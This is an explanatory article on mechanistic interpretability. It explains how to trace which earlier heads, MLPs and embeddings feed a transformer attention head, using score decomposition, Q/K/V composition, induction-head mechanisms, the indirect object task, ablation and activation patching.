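# Finding the upstream heads and components that feed an attention head

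## How an attention head receives information from earlier components

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers to compute, at each position, a score for every possible next token. A typical layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, often single out one attention head because it does something recognisable, such as attending from a pronoun to the person it refers to. Studying the head alone does not settle how the model does this, because a head in a late layer operates on vectors that earlier layers have already altered,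 and those layers may have done the difficult part of the computation. Tracing upstream means finding which earlier parts of the network affect the head, and by what route.

### The residual stream

Most of the vocabulary comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of very small transformers with attention heads and no MLPs. At each token position the network carries one long vector. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use constantly, this vector has 768 entries. It starts as the input embedding, a learned vector for the token plus another for its position. Every attention head and every MLP then adds an output vector of its own. The running total is the residual stream, and the things that add to it (the embedding, the heads, the MLPs) are the components. If o_i(p)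 stands for what component i has added at position p, the stream entering a given layer is

x(p) = o_1(p) + o_2(p) + … + o_n(p)

An attention layer's output is a sum with a separate term for each head. Textbooks usually describe the layer as concatenating its heads' results and multiplying them by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one piece per head gives exactly the same output.

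GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head in the tenth layer has nine layers before it, each with 12 heads and one MLP, which together with the embedding make 118 terms at every position. Everything that influences the head arrives through those terms. Some of them may cancel. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons write the negative of what is already in the residual stream, which in effect deletes it, so an early component's output may no longer be there ten layers later.

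### What one head computes

A head "reads" the stream by multiplying it by three matrices of learned weights. At the destination d, the position where the head will write its output, W_Q produces a query. At every position s from the start of the text up to d, W_K produces a key and W_V produces a value. In GPT-2 small, each of these vectors has 64 entries.

1. The dot product of the query at d with the key at s, divided by the square root of 64, gives the attention score for that pair of positions.
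2. The softmax function exponentiates the scores for destination d and divides each by their total. The resulting weights are positive and sum to one, and they form the attention pattern, A(d,s).
3. The head averages the values using these weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, converts the average back into a vector of 768 entries, which the head adds to the stream at d.

The four matrices only ever act in pairs, so two products are enough to describe the head: W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. In these terms,

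score(d,s) = x(d)ᵀ W_QK x(s) / √64

output(d) = Σ_s A(d,s) W_OV x(s)

The first product determines where the head attends, and the second determines what it moves from there and in what form. Both are 768 by 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64 because each passes through a 64-dimensional bottleneck. Most directions in the stream therefore have no effect on a given head's queries, and the same is true of its keys and values. An earlier component can thus write a very large vector without affecting a later head.

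### Splitting the score into pairs of writers

The score is bilinear: hold the stream at one position fixed and the score is linear in the stream at the other. Since the stream is a sum at both positions, the score can be multiplied out like a product of two brackets:

score(d,s) = Σ_i Σ_j o_i(d)ᵀ W_QK o_j(s) / √64

The expanded attention score has one term for each pair of components that write to the residual stream, one at the destination and one at the source. For the tenth-layer head in GPT-2 small, a single score has 118 × 118 = 13,924 terms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses this expansion to trace what drives a head's attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) does too, but splits the stream into learned features instead of components.

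Each term in an attention score depends on two components, one at the destination and one at the source, which makes it hard to credit either one separately. Suppose the stream at the destination is the sum of an embedding e and a vector a from an earlier head, and the stream at the source is the sum of an embedding f and a vector b from another head. The score then has four terms: e with f, e with b, a with f, and a with b. If only the last is large, removing either a or b destroys the match, so each appears responsible for all of it. There is no good way to assign a share of the score to a alone, because a contributes nothing unless b is present.

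The value side is simpler because the head's output is linear in the residual stream when the attention weights are held fixed. The output at position d is therefore the sum of A(d,s) W_OV o_j(s) over every earlier component j and source position s.

Additivity fails at the step from scores to attention weights. Softmax responds only to differences between scores at the same destination. If two positions score 4 and 2, they receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, while adding 3 to only the second changes them to 0.27 and 0.73. A writer that contributes heavily to a score may therefore have no influence on the pattern if it contributes just as heavily at the competing positions, so Franco and colleagues evaluate the whole row of scores before deciding whether a writer matters. Kamath and colleagues concede that their method cannot automatically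 identify the important inhibitory effects, which explain why a head did not attend elsewhere.

Real models also complicate the formula, mostly without changing its form. Many, including GPT-2, add constant bias vectors to queries and keys, which contribute a few extra terms. Others encode position by rotating queries and keys, which makes W_QK depend on the distance between the two positions. Franco and colleagues prove that, if the query and key matrices have full rank, a suitable transformation of the stream reduces both cases to a bilinear form with one fixed matrix per head.

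Layer normalisation is harder to handle. Before a head reads the stream, the model subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their spread. Elhage and colleagues observe that everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights, and that the division multiplies all terms by a common factor. The split is therefore exact on a single recorded run. However, changing one component also changes the factor, which slightly alters every other term.

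Some recent models no longer have a single running sum. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) studies a design with several parallel streams, which learned matrices mix at every layer, and warns that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model, has four streams. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* that switching off the mixing between streams in the second half of its layers raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 1.9 percent, while switching it off in the first half raised perplexity by 41 percent. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes another design, in which a layer's input is a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs.

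The decomposition still holds in such models. Multiplying out the update rule that Peng and colleagues give shows that each earlier output reaches a head as one term of a sum, now scaled by a number that depends on the mixing matrices. But those matrices depend on the token and its context, so altering one component can change the weight on others. Peng and colleagues recorded the matrices on an ordinary run and froze them before intervening. The rest of the terminology assumes the plain sum used in GPT-2.

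### Three kinds of composition

An earlier component can affect a later head through the later head's query, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues introduced the terms Q-, K- and V-composition for these three routes between pairs of heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, defines them by which of the later head's matrices takes the earlier component's output as input. The same division works when the earlier component is an MLP or the embedding.

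- **Q-composition** runs through W_Q at the destination and changes what the head matches against. For example, an earlier head marks the last word of a question as calling for a year, and the later head then attends to years.
- **K-composition** runs through W_K at the source and changes which positions match. For example, an earlier head copies each token's identity onto the position after it, so that a later head can find whatever followed the previous "Aunt" (this is the core of the two-head mechanism known as induction).
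- **V-composition** runs through W_V at the source and changes what the head carries away. For example, an earlier head brings the subject of a clause to the comma that ends it, and a later head attends to the comma and picks up the subject.

Q- and K-composition alter the attention pattern, but V-composition does not. When one head feeds another through V-composition, the pair behaves like a single head whose pattern is the product of the two patterns and whose W_OV is the product of the two W_OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition have no equally simple form because their effects pass through the softmax.

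These differences matter when interpreting a head's attention pattern. In the comma example, the pattern shows that the later head attends strongly to the comma, but not that the comma's position now holds information about a noun from several words earlier.

### Senders, receivers and effects

The head under investigation is the receiver, and an earlier component that might feed it is a sender. An edge is the direct connection from one sender to one input (query, key or value) of one receiver. GPT-2 small has 31,320 edges into its attention heads, counting the embedding and the MLPs as senders, and any of them may matter at one token position but not at another. Most presumably contribute nothing to a given task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation responsible for some behaviour. In practice, this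 is a short list of components and edges claimed to produce that behaviour.

A sender can affect a receiver by more than one route. It may write a vector that the receiver reads straight from the stream, and it may also change the output of an intermediate head that the receiver reads. The direct effect is the sender's effect along the chosen edge, with the intermediate heads held at their ordinary values. The total effect is its effect along all routes together. The two can differ widely. For example, if a sender raises a score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through an intermediate head, its total effect is only 0.2, assuming that effects simply add, and the sender might be overlooked in a test of total effects alone.

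What counts as a "direct" effect is partly a convention. Wang and colleagues isolate direct effects with path patching, which replaces a sender's output only along chosen routes. Their version holds the other attention heads fixed but recomputes the MLPs, so a route from sender to receiver through an MLP still counts as direct. Under a stricter definition that also holds the MLPs fixed, the same sender's measured effect could be weaker or stronger.

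### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence about tracing concerns one small task, which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The model receives the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Four positions have standard labels. IO is the indirect object, "Mary"; S1 and S2 are the first and second "John", the subject; and END is the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. The researchers generated many such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They varied the order in which the two names first appear so that the model could not find the answer from position alone.

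Picking the name that occurs only once solves the task. This rule requires information from several positions to come together at END, and only attention heads can carry it there, but the rule doesn't determine how they do so. Adhikari trained tiny transformers from scratch on a symbolic version of the task with six names and a fixed format. A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about one half. With two heads in that single layer, the model answered perfectly. Neither head has an earlier head to read from, so this model solves the task without composition between heads. Its format is far more rigid than English, so the result provides little direct evidence about GPT-2, but it does show that the mechanism can't be inferred from correct answers alone.

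Wang and colleagues measure success mainly by the logit difference, which is the logit for IO minus the logit for S. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token, before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the model scores IO above S in 99.3 percent of cases. IO's average probability is only 49 percent, since many other words could follow "gave a drink to".

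The logit difference excludes those other words, so it isolates the choice between the two names. However, it can't detect a component that promotes names in general, because raising the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally leaves the difference unchanged. If disturbing a component reduces the difference from 3.56 to zero, the two names have equal scores. A negative value means that "John" has the higher score.

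## What must be shown before a head is credited with an algorithm

If removing a head cuts the logit difference from 3.56 to 1, the model was relying on that head to choose between the names, but we still don't know what the head computed. Researchers nonetheless use phrases such as "this head performs induction", which can mean anything from "it is active when text repeats" to "it is one half of a known algorithm". The following four claims, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, need to be distinguished.

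| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Without the head, the model continues repeated text less well | Ablation (replacing the head's output with an uninformative value), compared with ablation of similar heads and with the effect on other tasks |
| Behaviour | At a repeated token, the head attends to whatever followed it last time and raises that token's logit | Attention patterns and outputs, measured over a stated set of texts |
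| Step | The head finds the position whose preceding token matches the current one | Controlled changes to the information the step is supposed to use |
| Algorithm | An earlier head marks each position with the token before it, and this head matches those marks | Tests of the edges between the named heads, and of whether those heads are enough together |

Even a claim that a component is important needs a control, because damaging almost any highly active component makes a model worse at producing text. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for claims about how models explain their own answers, recommends comparing a component with others of the same kind in the same layer. In one of its checks, the selected components had 2.85 times the effect of random ones. When the score covered a whole output sequence, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one random component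 reproduced 104 percent of the full effect.

Showing that a head matters does not establish which step it performs, either. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) demonstrates this with prompts that ask a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to add or subtract clock times. Zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, against at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's original output over the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. Yet this head evidently carries something less specific than the instruction to add or subtract. When Quirke copied its output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the copied output came from a prompt requesting the same operation as the target prompt. No head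 passed Quirke's transfer tests cleanly, but there was no known positive case of exactly this type on which to check the method, so some of the failures may be due to the test itself.

### How two heads carry out induction

Induction means completing [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues worked out how a pair of heads does this in a two-layer model without MLPs.

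1. At the position of B, a first-layer head attends to the token before it and adds a copy of A's identity to the residual stream. The stream at B now holds two facts in different directions: the token here is B, and A came before. This is the previous-token head.
2. At the second A, a head in the next layer forms its query from the identity of the current token.
3. The same head's keys read the "came before" directions. The key at B therefore matches the query, and the head attends to B.
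4. The head's W_OV matrix reads B's own identity and raises the logit for B.

The large term in the expanded attention score pairs the embedding at the destination with the previous-token head's output at the source, so this is K-composition. The identity of B barely affects where the head attends, but it determines what the head copies.

A single attention layer cannot perform induction on arbitrary tokens. In the first layer, the residual stream at B contains only B's embedding and position, so the attention score from the second A to B would be the same if the text had begun [C][B] instead of [A][B]. A head in that layer can still imitate induction for common pairs by learning from training data that B often follows A.

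Adding more heads to a single layer helps only if the layer becomes very large. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that the number of heads times the embedding size times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the embedding size can stay constant while the precision grows with the logarithm of the length. The proof uses a text that alternates filler tokens with data bits. A marker replaces one filler token and appears again at the end, and the right answer is the bit that followed the first marker. In a one-layer model, the bits' contribution to each head's weighted average doesn't depend on the first marker's position. All the bits therefore pass through the same summary, whose size is set by the number of heads, the embedding size and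 the precision. Any one of the bits must be recoverable from that summary, so it can't be much shorter than the list of bits.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, altered the architecture so that each key could directly mix in the key from the previous position. With this change, one-layer models developed strong in-context learning, the ability to use earlier tokens to predict later ones better. Ordinary one-layer models show little of this ability.

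A head that performs induction on arbitrary tokens in an ordinary transformer must therefore depend on something upstream. The architecture alone is enough to show this, but not to show which component the head depends on.

### Two definitions of an induction head

Elhage and colleagues explained induction heads by reading their mechanism from the weights. That analysis was impractical for the models Olsson and colleagues wanted to study, which had MLPs and up to 13 billion parameters, so they defined the heads by behaviour. They gave the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and calculated two scores. Prefix matching measures how much a head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Copying measures how much the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Using random tokens excludes heads that have only learned which words tend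 to go together.

The criteria for the label have since loosened further. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a high prefix-matching score is enough by itself, since copying ability is spread over nearly all heads.

The two definitions largely agree in small models without MLPs, where Olsson and colleagues found that their scores correlate well with measures computed from the weights. They also state that they could not fully reverse-engineer the more complex heads in large models. A head that works by the two-head mechanism should pass the behavioural test, but passing the test doesn't show that a head works that way. The textbook account is incomplete even in two-layer models, and a head twenty layers deep can read from hundreds of other components. The common claim that induction heads drive in-context learning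 in large models uses the behavioural definition, even when a diagram of the two-head mechanism accompanies it.

Random tokens also reveal little about what a head does in ordinary text. They have no grammar or meaning, so repetition is almost the only useful cue, and a head with a more complicated function may simply respond to that. For example, the abilities of two heads could not be inferred from their prefix-matching scores. One, in the 13-billion-parameter model, scored 0.85. Given the same sentences in English, French and German, it attended to the earlier translation of the word that came next. Another, which scored 0.94, matched lines built on the same template and placed about 65 percent of its attention on the correct positions.

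### One attention pattern, several mechanisms

If a head attends perfectly from the second A to B throughout a repeated random sequence, it may be using the textbook mechanism, but at least two other mechanisms would produce the same pattern.

The head might match a prefix longer than one token. When a whole block repeats, the token before A repeats too, so a head that searches for the pair [X][A] attends to the same B as a head that searches for A alone. In a replication published with the work of Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that induction heads in two-layer models match two-token prefixes as well as single tokens. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found similar behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They scrambled a phrase from Shakespeare into three different orders and showed the model each order three times, interleaved.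 Every token then had several possible successors, and a head matching only one token should have divided its attention evenly among them. Most of the heads they examined favoured the successor from the matching order, though one began to do so only after the first three phrases. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent induction over prefixes of any fixed length, so a model's depth does not show which prefix length its heads use.

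The other possibility is position arithmetic, for which Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position, say 7, into the residual stream at the second A. The later head turns this into a query for position 8 and attends there. This mechanism uses no previous-token head, and the crucial information reaches the later head through its query instead of its key.

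Upstream interventions can distinguish these cases. Removing the previous-token head's contribution from the later head's keys should destroy the pattern if the later head uses the textbook mechanism, but leave it intact if the head uses position arithmetic. Changing only the token before the first A should weaken attention to B if the head matches longer prefixes. A real head may combine mechanisms, so each intervention may have only a partial effect.

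### Heads outside the task that named them

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 over a broad sample of text, including two that earlier research had named after a single task. One was known for computing the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also links the parts of years that the tokenizer splits (from "776" back to "1" in 1776) and the pieces of long words. These behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, so the researchers are fairly confident that the head does three unrelated jobs. Even the description of the job involving years was slightly wrong, because the head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for the rest of the century.

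The other head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in the broad sample was a multiple-choice question. It appears to copy whatever content earlier processing has marked as relevant, including in dialogue and sentiment classification. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they don't have a description precise enough to test.

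Upstream evidence can also be necessary to make sense of an attention pattern. In 98 percent of 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly, one head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any correct one. Yet in a passage about Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambia-related information at the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

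These heads show that a task-based name can be accurate on its original task and badly incomplete elsewhere. They are a few hand-picked examples from one model, so they don't show how often such names mislead. Another example is Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit, where induction heads help signal the position of a repeated name.

### When a full trace is unnecessary

Behavioural labels are still useful for finding heads worth studying, and a prefix-matching score takes little compute to run on every head in a model. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that removing the 1 or 3 percent of heads with the highest scores damaged in-context learning far more than removing the same number of random heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues more generally that researchers need behavioural data to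 sketch a plausible mechanism. But the search will miss some heads. For example, Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", a form of induction on rhyme that a score based on identical tokens doesn't detect.

A claim about one step can also be supported without a full trace. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words. They copied each head's output from a prompt containing a repeated sequence into one where the first occurrence had been replaced, and measured which upcoming token became more likely. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the token-copying heads ruined the copying of nonsense, while ablating the word-copying heads damaged translation and left verbatim copying intact. With 32 token-copying heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence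 it had been asked to repeat. This is good evidence that the two sets of heads do different jobs, and it would still hold if the heads turned out to find their targets in an unexpected way. Attention alone would have been a rougher guide, since the token-copying score and the corresponding attention score correlated at 0.63, which means each accounts for only about 40 percent of the variation in the other.

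In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. Their method counts a loosely used verb such as "encodes" as a strong causal claim, so the figure is probably too high. Their distinction between "a circuit" and "the circuit" is still useful, because an intervention can show that one set of components can change the behaviour without ruling out another set that would do the same.

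### Where to stop

The strictest standard requires tracing back to the model's inputs. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports that some researchers reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that give a complete causal pathway from the model's inputs to its outputs. This requirement is sensible for a claim about an algorithm but excessive for a claim about a single step, provided that the researcher states what the head receives and tests that the head uses it.

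The textbook previous-token head is a natural place to stop tracing because it is in the first layer and can read only embeddings. Its attention pattern is also simple enough to check by substitution. Scherlis replaced it with exact attention to the preceding token and recovered 99 percent of the performance lost by ablating the head. In a larger model, several layers may contribute to the "A came before" mark. A researcher could reasonably stop at the mark after showing that changing only the mark redirects the later head. This would support the claim that the later head matches preceding tokens, but would not show how the model assembles the mark.

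An analysis that stops at a head's input has not shown that the source of that input is unimportant. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) records the attention patterns and values of the second-layer heads in a two-layer model, holds them fixed, and then ablates the outputs of the first-layer heads. Accuracy fell only from 99.99 to 99.98 percent. The first-layer heads therefore contribute almost nothing directly to the answer, but the recorded values already included their contribution to the second layer. The experiment shows that the final step of the computation happens in the second layer, but it does not test how that layer depends on the first.

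## Removing an earlier component and measuring the effect on a later head

The simplest way to test whether a head depends on an earlier component is to ablate that component, rerun the model and see what the head does. For example, without its previous-token head, a textbook induction head should stop attending to the correct position, and the model should stop predicting the repeated token. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace the method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 zeroed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed very little.

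*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses an ablation of this kind on Google's Gemma-2 9B. The model reads 16 sums whose answers are all one too high, then answers a new sum the same way. Ablating the previous-token heads almost completely restored ordinary addition. The paper attributes the extra one to a different group of heads, which the previous-token heads plausibly feed. The ablation result is consistent with this but can't establish it, because the previous-token heads could have affected the answer by another route.

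Even a simple ablation can remove the wrong thing if it is applied at the wrong point. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for GPT-2 small that "removed" a head by zeroing a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output. W_O has already mixed all twelve heads by then, so the slice contains part of each. The head should be zeroed just before W_O, where each head still has its own 64 entries. On a simple copying task, the effects of the 144 heads under the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. For models in which several heads share keys and values, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) replaces each head's output just before W_O, which avoids disturbing the other heads that use the same keys and values.

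Huang then used half of the copying examples to choose five heads and the other half to test them. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. So the five heads matter for copying. But four of them are in the first two layers, and in a larger rerun the gap between their effects on copying and on arithmetic was no bigger than random sets of heads often produce. Huang doesn't claim that they compute induction. A head that early can influence nearly everything after it, including any induction head, without supplying anything specific to induction.

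### Why ablation measures a total effect

When a researcher ablates sender i, the stream that reaches a later receiver changes in two ways:

x′(p) − x(p) = [o_i′(p) − o_i(p)] + Σ_j [o_j′(p) − o_j(p)]

The first bracket is the change in the sender's own vector. The sum covers every component j between the sender and the receiver, each of which recomputes its output from the altered stream. An ordinary ablation passes both parts to the receiver, so it measures the total effect.

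Removing a sender could cut a receiver's attention to the right token from 0.8 to 0.3 even if the receiver reads only an intermediate head that depends on the sender. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a similar ambiguity in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A component may act only through a second one, or it may act directly while the second one boosts or dampens its signal. Ordinary interventions on whole components cannot distinguish these two cases.

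A null result is also ambiguous, because the earlier component's direct and indirect effects on the later head can cancel. Ablation is still a sensible first test because it takes only one run per component for each prompt and requires no assumptions about how the component's effect reaches the head.

### Subtracting the sender from one input

A narrower test leaves the rest of the model alone and subtracts the sender's vector only from what the receiver reads. To test Q-composition, for example, the researcher computes the query from x(d) − o_i(d) while the keys and values still come from the full stream. Nothing between sender and receiver has a chance to respond. Ignoring layer normalisation, the attention score changes by exactly

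−o_i(d)ᵀ W_QK x(s) / √64

which removes from the expanded attention score every term in which component i writes at the destination.

Adhikari ran this test on a second model trained on the symbolic version of the indirect object task, this time with two layers and one head in each. A prompt consists of a start token, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a token that asks for the answer. Six names and two possible orders give 60 prompts in all. The residual stream has only eight entries, and there are no MLPs or layer normalisation, so the second head can read nothing except the embeddings and the first head's output. Subtracting the first head's output from the second head's inputs, one input at a time, reduced accuracy as follows:

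| Input from which the first head's output was subtracted | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query | about 100% |
| Value | about 93.33% |
| Key | about 26.67% |

If these are percentage points lost from a perfect score, the model failed on all 60 prompts in the first case, 56 in the second and 16 in the third. The second head therefore depends on the first mainly through its queries and values, although the paper's abstract describes "query-key interactions". From the final token, the second head attends mostly to the repeated name, where the first head has already gathered information about the earlier names. This may explain why the values matter.

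These percentages add up to 220 because the model needs more than one of the routes at the same time, so they can't be read as each route's share of the total effect. After the subtraction from the query, the model was almost never right, whereas a model that only lacked the information about which name was repeated could pick one of the two names in the prompt and be right about half the time. Some of the extra damage may occur because subtraction leaves the second head with a query unlike any it received in training. A drop in accuracy after subtraction is good evidence that the receiver uses the edge, but it is a poor measure of how much information the edge carries.

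### Choosing a counterfactual prompt

The usual remedy is to replace the sender's output with one the model might really have produced, normally its output on a second prompt. Copying an output from one run into another is called activation patching. The measured effect then reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in outputs from "The Louvre is in" helps locate the components that process the landmark, while patching in outputs from an Italian translation helps locate those that register the language. A component whose output is the same on both prompts will appear to have no effect, even if the model relies on it heavily.

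The table below lists several counterfactuals for the indirect object task and is modeled on a list by Heimersheim and Nanda. The original prompt is "Mary and John … John" (answer: Mary).

| Counterfactual | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer and its position | The first two names |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer | Its position |
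| John and Mary … John | The position of the right answer | The right answer |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names, and the fact that one is repeated | The sentence structure |

The choice of which names to change in the prompt can determine which heads a search finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for the three Name Movers, the late heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. Activation patching detected at most one of the three when they changed only the second mention of the subject, as in the first row, but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the two names in the opening clause instead.

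For an upstream search, a useful counterfactual prompt changes what the sender is thought to supply and leaves the receiver's other inputs intact. For example, the induction sequence [A][B] … [A] could become [C][B] … [A]. The previous-token information stored at B then changes from A to C, but the final token still produces a query for A. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like this one for exploration, and a wide range of changes for confirming a finished explanation.

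### What to put in the sender's place

Replacing a component's output with zero is easiest, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is not necessarily neutral for the model. A head's output usually has a constant part and a part that varies with the text. Zeroing removes both, and later components may rely on the constant part. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces an output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the effect depends on which prompts are in it. Ordinary indirect object sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the fact that some name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also computed a separate mean for each sentence template,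 because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. Mean ablation can still produce an artificial input for later heads, since the average of the vectors for twenty names need not resemble the vector for any name.

Copying the value from one counterfactual prompt (resample ablation) avoids this but brings in specific wrong information. The receiver may then attend to the wrong name instead of merely attending less to the right one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also lists optimal ablation, which uses the constant vector that least damages the model's predictions.

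The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five most important heads for a set of school mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B caused a drop of 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means, a gap well within the spread between runs. The choice mattered more in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which tried to find the heads in GPT-2 small that take over when others fail. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour less well when researchers fill in the rest of the model with resampled values instead of means. These results suggest that the large effects of removing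 whole groups of heads tend to persist when the replacement value changes, while rankings and fine comparisons may not.

Researchers can also add random noise, usually to the embeddings of the important tokens, which avoids the need for a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda show why this is a bad choice for studying a receiver. On ordinary prompts, the Name Movers give the right name an average attention of 0.58. When the second mention of the subject is replaced by the other name, they attend just as selectively to the name that is now correct. When noise is added to that token instead, they give 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the values of the S-Inhibition heads, earlier heads that reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name. This recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it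 after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently disturbed the receivers as well as removing the information they needed.

### The number-range experiment

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) compare noise with a real counterfactual in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They gave GPT-2 small the text "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N between 0 and 100. The model tends to continue with a number somewhat larger than N, and assigns 88.1 percent of its probability to numerical completions. For each head in turn, they replaced its output with the output it produces on an altered prompt, and ran the rest of the model on the original. The altered prompt either had noise added to the embedding of N or had a different number in place of N.

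They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

| Heads given the altered prompt | Numerical completions: noise | Numerical completions: another number | KL: noise | KL: another number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 (layer 5, head 6) | 82.5% | 88.0% | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% | 2.328 | 3.108 |

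A researcher who used only noise would list heads 5.6 and 6.1 among those that use N, but giving them another number in place of N has almost no effect on whether the completion is a number. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that these two heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise removes that information, but replacing 20 with 70 preserves it. The bottom row fits this reading. When every head received another number, the overall predictions changed even more than under noise but remained numerical, so the model was still completing a range, though the wrong one.

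The right replacement depends on what the search is for. A search for heads that carry the value of N should replace it with another number, because this excludes heads that only detect numbers. A search for heads that detect numbers needs a prompt without one. An ordinary word, as in "The organization estimates that well-", would be a better replacement than noise, because noise could cause the same drop by giving a head an input it can't process. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concede that they can't say which method is more accurate without knowing the true mechanism.

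### Which run to alter

Activation patching with two prompts can be done in either direction. In noising, the researcher runs the original prompt but replaces the sender's output with its output from the counterfactual prompt. If the receiver stops working, the sender's original output was necessary in that setting. In denoising, the researcher runs the counterfactual prompt and inserts the sender's output from the original prompt. If the receiver starts working again, that output was sufficient, given everything else in the counterfactual run.

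Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising can give different results, and explain the difference with logic gates. If the receiver needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't repair it because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, noising only one has no effect, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. A researcher who uses only noising or only denoising can therefore miss both senders.

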